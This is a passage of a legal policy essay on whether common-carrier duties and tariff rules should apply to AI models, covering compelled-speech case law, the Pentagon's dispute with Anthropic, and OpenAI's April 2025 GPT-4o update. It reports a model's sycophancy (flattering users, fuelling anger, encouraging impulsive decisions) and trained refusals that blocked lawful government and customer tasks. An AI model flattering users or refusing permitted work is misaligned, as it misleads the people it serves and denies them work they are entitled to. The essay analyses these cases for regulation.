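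The result may well depend on the task. When a model transcribes a meeting or translates a contract, the ideas are all the customer's, so a ban on refusing the job because of the speaker's politics is much like a rule for telephone companies. When a model chooses and ranks news stories, it does what Facebook's feed does. When it writes an essay about abortion, its provider has the strongest claim to be treated as an author. Lawmakers would prefer one rule for each product, but in *Moody* the justices told the lower courts to look at each function separately.

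### Is a behavioral specification an editorial policy?

The majority in *Moody* relied heavily on Facebook's Community Standards and YouTube's Community Guidelines, which list the kinds of posts each company disfavors. It treated the platforms' algorithms as a way of applying those rules. A behavioral specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec is similar because it records the judgments of people at the company, which then trains its models to follow them.

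The Model Spec differs from Facebook's standards in two important ways. First, Facebook's standards apply regardless of what a user wants, and the majority expressly declined to address feeds that only give people what they seem to like. Users can override many of the Model Spec's defaults, so a roast that a user requested is weak evidence of OpenAI's opinions. Second, a specification controls behavior less reliably than a list of banned posts does. A refusal is fairly clearly the company's choice if it follows a written rule, but not if the company never intended it and would fix it if it noticed. Providers would therefore have a legal reason to write down more of their rules.

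Safety refusals may have less constitutional protection than political ones. A company that declines to write racist propaganda is rejecting a message, but a company whose classifier stops the water company's engineer from getting a script to test pump controllers is trying to prevent an attack, not express an opinion. The Court drew a comparable distinction in 2006, when it ruled that law schools had to admit military recruiters, despite objecting to the military's policies, because hosting job interviews was not speech. Providers could reply that computer code can be speech, as a federal appeals court recognized in 2001. But a legislature that imposes a duty to serve should write a safety exception into the law rather than rely on the First Amendment for one.

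Florida's law shows how rules designed for platforms could interfere with safety updates. It bars platforms from changing their content rules more than once every 30 days. If a model's launch counted as a rule change, a similar law for models would have stopped Anthropic from replacing Fable 5's hidden limit until 30 days after the release. Florida also requires platforms to apply their standards "in a consistent manner". A model that by chance refuses a question one day and answers it the next could violate that requirement even if no one had treated a customer unfairly.

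Both states also require platforms to explain individual removals. Governments may generally require businesses to disclose plain facts if this does not unduly burden their speech. The Eleventh Circuit thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while the Fifth Circuit thought platforms could expand the systems they had. The Supreme Court did not resolve this. Texas told the Court that a short automatic notice would be enough, and Alito noted that platforms already give similar explanations under European law. A duty to tell users when a filter has blocked or weakened an answer therefore seems much easier to defend than a duty to answer.

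### The government as a customer

Even when a government can't order a company to change a product for everyone, it can often refuse to buy the product. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

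The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideological dogma. If Congress imposed the order's rule on every chatbot, the rule would have much the same problem as HB 20, because the government would be naming the opinions it wanted less of. The rule is easier to defend as a condition of purchase, because an agency that uses a model to write letters to the public is paying for its own speech and may decide what those letters say.

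The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts, collect documents from the seller, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. The order lets companies meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing their specifications or the standing instructions they give the model, and it directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive. In practice, the order is closer to a disclosure rule than to the ban in HB 20.

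The government's power as a buyer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the program. An AI provider could make a similar argument if the government refused to buy a special version for agencies and insisted that the company change the model everyone uses. This could matter because training a separate model is expensive, and a company might prefer to change the one it has. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic tested how much a buyer can demand about military use.

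### A duty to answer every lawful question

A state law requiring a model to "answer all lawful questions without regard to viewpoint" would combine a duty to answer with a duty to treat viewpoints equally. HB 20 separates the two by letting a platform exclude a whole subject as long as it treats all sides alike. Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only the posts that supported it. Under HB 20's rule, a model provider could therefore refuse to discuss Al-Qaeda at all, even with a history student, while under the hypothetical law it would have to answer the student's lawful questions.

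The law would also override most of Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters, since the requests they catch are mostly lawful.

#### Medical caution

Suppose a cancer patient asks how to use an herbal extract in place of chemotherapy, and a cautious model responds with a warning that the extract does not work and advice to see a doctor. A law that only requires the model to ignore the patient's viewpoint would allow this warning, because a believer and a skeptic would both get it. The warning may be illegal, however, if the law forbids the model to disfavor a viewpoint in its answer. The Supreme Court read HB 20 in roughly the second way. It said that platforms could no longer label or remove posts for their viewpoint, including posts that recommend phony treatments, discourage vaccination or encourage teenagers to harm themselves.

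Some medical caution is unrelated to viewpoint, such as a model declining to suggest a dose until it has the patient's age and a list of their other medicines. A duty to answer could push the model to guess, and the provider might then be sued, as Character.AI was over its chatbots' conversations. A legislature that compels an answer would in fairness have to protect the provider from liability for it, which would leave an injured patient without compensation.

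#### Propaganda

A political consultant asks for 200 comments against a ballot measure, each in the voice of a different invented voter. HB 20's approach would allow a provider that objects to the deception to refuse such requests from every side. The imagined law would not, since writing the comments is usually legal. The same goes for a leaflet that praises a terrorist group, as long as the customer isn't working with the group.

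The provider's constitutional argument is strongest here, because the provider would have to create, on demand, a message it rejects. The state could answer that the consultant is the real speaker and the model only a tool. That is plausible when the model corrects the consultant's spelling, but much less so when it invents the 200 voters, their reasons and every word they say.

#### Disputed facts

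A social media feed can show two contradictory posts, but a model asked whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election has to give one answer, and the accurate answer is no. A law requiring equal treatment of both positions would make the model less truthful. Even the federal purchasing order has this tension, because it requires both accuracy and neutrality, and the evidence sometimes favors one party's claim.

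A complaint about bias is more reasonable where the evidence is mixed or the dispute is about values. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, review studies that found mostly liberal leanings in existing models, and conservative ones on some issues. They write that these leanings can come from the training data or a company's deliberate choices, and that extra training against harmful content can accidentally add bias. A provider could therefore violate a strict neutrality rule without meaning to favor anyone.

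A regulator could test refusals more easily than answers. For example, it could send a model 1,000 requests for a satirical poem about a Democratic politician and 1,000 matching requests about a Republican. If the model refused 20 of the first group and 90 of the second (invented figures), the regulator could ask the provider to explain the difference. The method doesn't work for factual questions, because two claims that look symmetrical may not be equally true. European law mostly avoids giving regulators this job. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to civic debate, including risks from models built into them. They say European rules deal with political bias only as a byproduct.

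A narrower rule would have a better chance of surviving in court. HB 20 also forbids platforms to punish users for opinions they express elsewhere, a provision the Supreme Court did not analyze. A similar rule for AI would stop a provider from closing a political party's account because of the party's positions, much as a telephone company may not cut off a campaign office. The provider could still decline to write the party's leaflets or ban the account for fraud or an attempted cyberattack.

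## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over lawful uses

A telephone company may not disconnect a customer because it dislikes the customer's lawful business. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded a similar promise from Anthropic to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

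### The two exceptions and the ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. By January 2026 their usage policy allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and attack it without a person deciding. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

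That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

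Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who would decide doubtful cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later declared that the company had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's two limits, a commander could hardly wait for a supplier's approval during an attack.

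On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government has not disputed it. Officials did not carry out the threat to compel supply. The two threats were inconsistent, since the designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that it was too important to do without.

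Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later Michael, who had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

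Trump and Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department switched to other suppliers, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. This resembles a carrier's duty not to stop service without permission, except that neither man named a law that required Anthropic to continue. Amodei had already offered to help with the switch.

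### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon routinely uses the Act to get its orders for weapons parts filled first, and in 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that obeys has a defense if other customers sue over their delayed orders.

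The Act thus creates something like a duty to serve, owed mainly to the government. Its regulations include a nondiscrimination rule, which bars a supplier from charging more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, or from attaching different terms. But a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply.

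Anthropic could have invoked both exceptions, arguing that its usage policy was an established term, especially since its ordinary customers had to accept stricter limits than the Pentagon did, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less was a product it did not sell. The government would probably have replied that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions the national defense requires, and that Claude Gov showed Anthropic could make special versions. The order for General Motors to make ventilators somewhat supports the government, because General Motors was a car company. But making an unfamiliar machine is different from removing limits that the maker considers necessary for safety, and courts do not seem to have decided whether the Act can require a company to do that.

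### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon based its designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. She relied mainly on Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, which he wrote three days after Hegseth announced the result. In it, Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin did not believe this, since the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without raising security concerns.

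Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fall under the 2010 law the Pentagon had invoked. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

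On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law with a wider definition, under which the risk may come from "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model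 shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

The majority rejected the speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts reviewed different actions. A wish for reliable suppliers might explain why the Pentagon would keep Claude out of its own systems, but it can't explain ordering the housing finance agency to stop using it or requiring every military contractor to boycott Anthropic. The appeals court considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The courts do disagree about that exclusion, and Lin's argument about motive seems stronger, since Michael's memo listed the press coverage among its reasons.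 But the majority is right that the ultimatum concerned a contract term, and that Anthropic had been public about its general views on AI safety for years without losing the Pentagon's business.

Because the statutes differ, both rulings can stand. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the boycott and one designation, while the appeals ruling leaves Claude excluded from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would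 probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a supplier choose among lawful uses?

Carriers can, and sometimes must, refuse unlawful uses. A federal gambling statute, for example, requires a telephone company to cut off a line once the police notify it in writing that a customer is using the line for illegal betting. But the company may not decide that legal betting is harmful and cut that off too. Supporters of "all lawful uses" want AI to work the same way, with Congress and the courts deciding what the military may do and suppliers providing the tools.

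The argument has democratic appeal, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If the three companies that receive most of the spending on model APIs all banned the same lawful use, the ban would work much like a law that no legislature had passed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, applies the argument to the military, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

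Hegseth undercut this argument when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Utility duties exist for customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, such as a town that depends on one water company. The Pentagon can switch suppliers more easily than most customers. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can just not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

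Limiting use to "lawful" purposes also constrains the Pentagon less than it constrains a private customer. If a bookmaker claims that its business is legal, the police and the courts can check. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is legal, and the public may never hear of it. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology adds to the worry. It is a good reason for Congress to update the law, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic set the missing limits itself.

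Another reply is that a model, unlike a telephone line, takes part in the act. A line carries an officer's order unchanged, and the people at either end decide what to do. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike. The company that trained such a system knows things about how it fails that a general doesn't.

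Carrier law supports part of this reply. A railroad may refuse freight that its cars can't carry safely, so a provider could reasonably refuse to let its model run a weapon it can't run reliably, at least until good tests show otherwise. That covers Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare. His objection to mass surveillance is harder to defend on this ground. He did raise a reliability concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main complaint was that such surveillance threatens democratic values even when it works. A carrier can't refuse service for that kind of reason. A regulator enforcing a duty to serve might therefore have upheld Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare and struck down its limit on mass surveillance.

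The reply is also weaker for routine work. When Claude translates a manual or schedules truck repairs, it contributes about as much to the fighting as the telephone does, but Anthropic was not trying to stop those uses.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and later changes

The dispute involved three kinds of limit, and a duty to serve would affect each of them differently.

#### The contract term

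The ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare was only a written term. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. A duty to serve would affect this kind of limit most directly, because a regulator could declare the term unreasonable and strike it out, though doing so would not change how Claude behaves.

#### The trained refusal

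By the same logic, Anthropic could have signed the "all lawful uses" term and Claude might still have refused a lawful order. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the CDC suspected malice. The appeals court, however, treated such refusals as evidence of risk.

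A duty to serve would only partly cover refusals trained into a model. Carriers traditionally have to provide only the kind of service they already offer the public, so a railroad that has never carried livestock need not start. Anthropic could argue that it offers a model with certain refusals and sells that model to everyone. A regulator might answer that Anthropic already adapted a version, Claude Gov, to one customer's needs, and that the FCC can order a telephone company to add adequate facilities. But an order to retrain a model would be much more intrusive than an order to accept a customer, and the provider would probably challenge it as compelled speech. A legislature that wanted to require retraining would have to say so explicitly, because "reasonable request" doesn't settle whether a customer can request a different model.

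#### The power to change the model later

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a battle. Anthropic's evidence that it could not do so went unanswered. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which then stays the same, and it cannot access military systems to change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov's monitoring program only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. Anthropic can change the model's behavior only by training a replacement, and the Pentagon tests each new model before deciding whether to install it.

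Most customers have much less protection than the Pentagon. When the water company's engineer uses Claude through an API, the provider can tighten a filter overnight without asking anyone, so it could actually do to a business what Michael feared Anthropic would do to the army.

The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers told Lin that their true concern was the risk of Anthropic secretly building its moral judgments into the next version, not live access. They said models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). The appeals court took up the same issue in April, when it ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates, according to the law firm Jones Walker.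 At the hearing in May, Katsas suggested that the Pentagon still had a concern even without a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, partly because Anthropic encodes restrictions into the model. The 2018 law covers manipulation at any stage of a product's life, from design to maintenance and retirement, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Anthropic decides what each new Claude will refuse, the buyer can't fully inspect the result, and the company had shown that it held firm views about what the military should do.

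Lin answered that testing protects the Pentagon, which need not install a new version it distrusts. That is mostly right, but tests can't cover every situation and might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. The better objection is that every supplier's model carries this risk. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left Anthropic's trustworthiness as the only difference. If openly stated principles make a supplier untrustworthy, companies will have a reason not to disclose theirs. The appeals court described Claude's constitution, Anthropic's behavioral specification, as one of the restrictions on the model, so a provider that publishes such a document may be giving the government evidence against itself.

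A duty to serve does little about later changes to a model, because a provider that changes its model isn't refusing anyone service. Forcing Anthropic to deliver a model under the Defense Production Act could even make the problem worse, because the Pentagon would then be relying on an unwilling company for software that nobody can fully inspect. Rules that guarantee advance notice of a new version, time to test it, and a right to keep running the old one would help more. The Pentagon already had most of these protections when it called Anthropic a threat.

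## GPT-4o: changing and withdrawing a model

When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, ordinary users had almost none of the Pentagon's protections. They got no advance notice and couldn't test the new version or keep the old one. The update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI reversed it within days. In August OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but brought it back after protests, then permanently retired it from ordinary accounts in February 2026. A telephone company would have had to give notice before changing its filed terms and get permission before withdrawing a service.

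### An update that flattered users

In training, OpenAI grades a model's answers by combining several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people sometimes reward agreeable answers. The new signal and other changes, such as better use of the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

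The result was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. Besides praising people, GPT-4o endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise mental health concerns.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Its automated tests were not broad enough, and none of the tests it required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

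OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow on April 29. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

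OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, explain their known limitations, and block a launch over bad behavior even when its metrics look good. These are sensible promises. Users have no obvious way to enforce them, but a tariff would provide one, at least in principle.

### How a tariff works

*Title 47* of the U.S. Code requires a telephone company to give the FCC and the public 120 days' notice before changing a filed price or practice. The FCC can shorten this period for good cause but can't lengthen it. It can also suspend the change for up to five months while it holds a hearing, where the company has to prove that a new charge is just and reasonable. If the FCC hasn't decided by the end of the suspension, the change takes effect.

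Local telephone companies typically use a quicker procedure. A price cut takes effect 7 days after filing, and a price increase or a change in terms takes effect after 15 days, unless the FCC intervenes. The FCC explains that the new tariff is then "deemed lawful", which means the agency can still order changes for the future but can't make the company refund what customers have already paid.

Under the filed-rate doctrine, neither side can depart from a tariff once it is in effect, even by agreement. The US Supreme Court's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Central Office Telephone, Inc.* (1998) shows the doctrine's harshest consequences. Central Office Telephone bought long-distance service from AT&T in bulk and resold it to smaller businesses. In 1989 an AT&T sales representative predicted that AT&T would connect new locations within 30 days of an order. Demand was higher than AT&T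 expected, orders ran late, and AT&T's bills gave Central Office's customers the whole bulk discount instead of the half that Central Office had chosen to pass on. Central Office sued for breach of contract, and a jury awarded it $13 million, which the trial judge cut to $1.154 million.

The Supreme Court took away all of it. AT&T's tariff required only "every reasonable effort" to meet a due date that AT&T set, and let a disappointed customer cancel the order. A guaranteed date would have been a privilege the tariff did not offer to others, so the promise was unenforceable even if AT&T had broken it deliberately. The Court relied on a 1912 case in which a railroad had agreed to put a carload of racehorses on a particularly fast train. The owner could not enforce that agreement either, because the railroad's tariff did not offer the fast train to everyone.

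The doctrine is meant to prevent secret favors. If a carrier's private promises were binding, it could "misquote" its terms to a favored customer and then honor the mistake. Even regulators have had little room to soften the rule. In a 1990 trucking case, the US Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's policy of excusing customers who had negotiated a rate below the filed one.

### A behavioral specification as a tariff

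A law requiring providers to file their behavioral specifications with a regulator and follow them would help some customers and hurt others. A provider could no longer quietly promise a favored customer a more permissive model. It could still sell a version with looser biology filters to vetted scientists, but it would have to file the conditions and accept everyone who met them.

The software firm behind the water company's maintenance assistant might be worse off. Suppose a provider's salesperson promises the firm that the model will write scripts to check pump controllers, but the filed specification requires the model to refuse requests that could help an attacker. The firm builds its product, and the model refuses to write the scripts. Under ordinary contract law, the firm might recover its losses. Under the filed-rate doctrine, it would probably get nothing, as Central Office did.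 A legislature that wanted specifications to bind providers would do better to make them a minimum, so that customers could also enforce private promises, except those that amounted to unjust discrimination.

#### Clear terms and vague ones

The easiest terms to enforce are those that anyone can check against a record. For example, a regulator could check whether a provider used the system prompt it filed, whether it let developers switch off a certain default, and whether a flagged request went to the model the provider had named as the fallback.

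Many principles are much less precise. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) notes that a former version of Anthropic's specification asked Claude to prefer the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", without elaboration. No customer could prove that an answer about tax law breached this principle, which has the same weakness as AT&T's "every reasonable effort". A provider with good lawyers would probably file a lot of similar language.

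The rule against sycophancy, which GPT-4o broke in April, is somewhere in between. Most people would agree that a model breaks it by praising an obviously terrible plan, but they might disagree about whether a sentence in a reply to someone who is grieving was flattering or kind.

Making a rule more precise can also make a model less helpful. Chan points out that a ban on helping people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons leaves it unclear whether the model may give general facts about them. A ban on all such facts would be clear, but it would stop the model from answering a history student's questions about these weapons. If providers were penalized for every ambiguity, they might choose the broader ban, which would make their models refuse more often.

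Principles can also conflict, as when honesty would require the model to reveal something dangerous. Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's Model Spec. A filed document could not settle them all in advance, though the Model Spec's ranking of instructions settles some.

#### Behavior that departs from the text

An AI provider can't make a model follow a specification as exactly as a telephone company can make its billing system charge the price it filed. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI did not change that rule, but its training produced a model that broke it.

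If each departure from a model's specification counted as an offense, the penalties would be absurd. A model that departed once in 100,000 answers would do so 10,000 times in a billion answers. At the Communications Act's $6,000 penalty for each tariff offense, the total would be $60 million. The Act also forbids a carrier to give anyone a privilege outside its tariff. Applied literally to AI models, this rule would make it illegal for a model to answer, by chance, a question it should refuse under its specification.

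A better rule would apply to rates of failure. For each important principle, the provider would file a test and the highest failure rate it considers acceptable, such as flattery in no more than 2% of test conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea. The regulator could then check the rate. If this rule had existed before April 2025, OpenAI would have found that it had a principle about sycophancy but no test that could block a launch. Providers would be tempted to train their models to pass the filed tests, so the regulator would need to keep some of its own test conversations secret.

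### What Europe's code requires

The EU has the closest existing system of filed specifications. Its AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

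The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse. According to Chan, of the research organization GovAI, a company must include the system prompt for each of its own products, since the same model may have different instructions in a chat app and in an API. In March 2026, Chan found that xAI had published such prompts and Anthropic had published those for its apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none.

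The report serves a different purpose from a tariff. Chan argues that it exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company has matched its safety measures to the model's risks, so the company needs to give details only where they could significantly affect those risks. The code doesn't require the company to show customers the full report, and it doesn't give them a right to sue over a broken principle. The company wouldn't have to tell the office if a model became ruder or less useful, as long as the model's large-scale risks stayed the same.

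The code's timing rules also differ from a tariff's. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for why the model's risks are acceptable no longer holds. If the cause is a planned change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to send the update to the AI Office. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends a shorter interim report without delay.

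Even if the code had existed in April, its rules would probably not have caught the update. OpenAI expected a subtle change and its tests looked good, so it would have had little reason to think its risk assessment had failed. The code would probably not have delayed the rollback either. Restoring a version that the company has already assessed doesn't normally undermine the assessment, so OpenAI could have acted without waiting.

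### The rollback under a 15-day notice rule

A telephone-style notice rule could have made the episode worse. If the rule covered only the specification's text, OpenAI would have had nothing to file in April, because that text did not change. The rule would therefore have to cover every significant change in the model's behavior.

Suppose OpenAI had to file each such change 15 days in advance, and filed the update on April 24. The update would have reached users on May 9. If OpenAI again took three days to notice the problem, it would have filed the correction on May 12 and put it into effect on May 27.

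| Step | What happened | 15 days' notice for every change | 15 days' notice, with immediate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update starts reaching users | April 24 | May 9 | May 9 |
| OpenAI sees the problem | April 27 | May 12 | May 12 |
| First correction | April 27 | May 27 | May 12 |
| Days before correction | 3 | 18 | 3 |

The rule would have kept the flattering version in use for 18 days instead of three, unless someone had found the flaw during the first waiting period. A written notice probably would not have been enough to help people find it, since OpenAI didn't know what to warn them about. The flaw became obvious once many people talked to the model. A notice period for models should therefore include access to the new version, at least for volunteers. OpenAI has said it will sometimes offer an optional "alpha" test before a release, which could serve the same purpose.

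Existing telephone law has exceptions, but they are too slow for a change needed on a Sunday night. A company can ask the FCC for special permission to skip the normal notice, and must receive it before filing the change. The FCC can also let a change take effect temporarily during its review, but only after the company justifies it in writing and affected people have a chance to comment.

For safety changes, the law should reverse this order. A provider could restore an earlier version or correct a harmful behavior at once, as long as it told customers the same day and filed its reasons within five business days. Europe's code uses the same deadline for updated reports. The regulator would review the change afterward and could order the provider to undo it. Rules for electric grids go further by setting deadlines for security patches.

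Restoring an earlier version is the easy case, because the regulator has already seen that version and customers have used it. A new filter is more likely to cause trouble. A customer like the software firm could lose a feature overnight after a change like Anthropic's tightening of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. A provider might also describe a commercial restriction as a safety update. In the later review, the provider should have to prove that the change addresses a real harm, just as a carrier has to justify a new charge.

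### Why long-distance companies stopped filing tariffs

The FCC first tried to excuse smaller long-distance companies from filing tariffs. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that the agency's power to "modify" the filing requirement did not allow this. The Court said the argument that the change would make telephone service more efficient should be made to Congress. The FCC eventually decided that most long-distance companies should not file tariffs at all.

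Congress responded in 1996 by telling the FCC to stop applying a rule to telephone companies if the rule was no longer needed to keep terms fair or protect consumers and dropping it would serve the public interest. From May 2000, long-distance companies without market power had to cancel their tariffs for domestic calls.

Once competition let customers switch companies, they had less need for a regulator to review prices. Public tariff filings also let competitors watch one another's prices, which made it easier to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. And the filed-rate doctrine let companies break promises that would have bound any other business.

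The same objections apply to AI models, perhaps more strongly, because providers revise their documents so often. OpenAI issued at least three editions of the Model Spec in 2025, including ones dated October 27 and December 18. If OpenAI had been required to give 120 days' notice, the October edition would have taken effect on February 24, 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had replaced it.

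A regulator can drop tariffs and still keep other duties. The FCC notes that newer local telephone companies can choose whether to file tariffs for certain services, but their terms must be reasonable either way. A law for AI could similarly require providers to publish their specifications, announce changes and treat similar customers alike, and leave the rest to ordinary contracts. Customers could then enforce promises that a tariff would have canceled.

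### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but restored the model only for paying subscribers. Some of them had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to a new model. Others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

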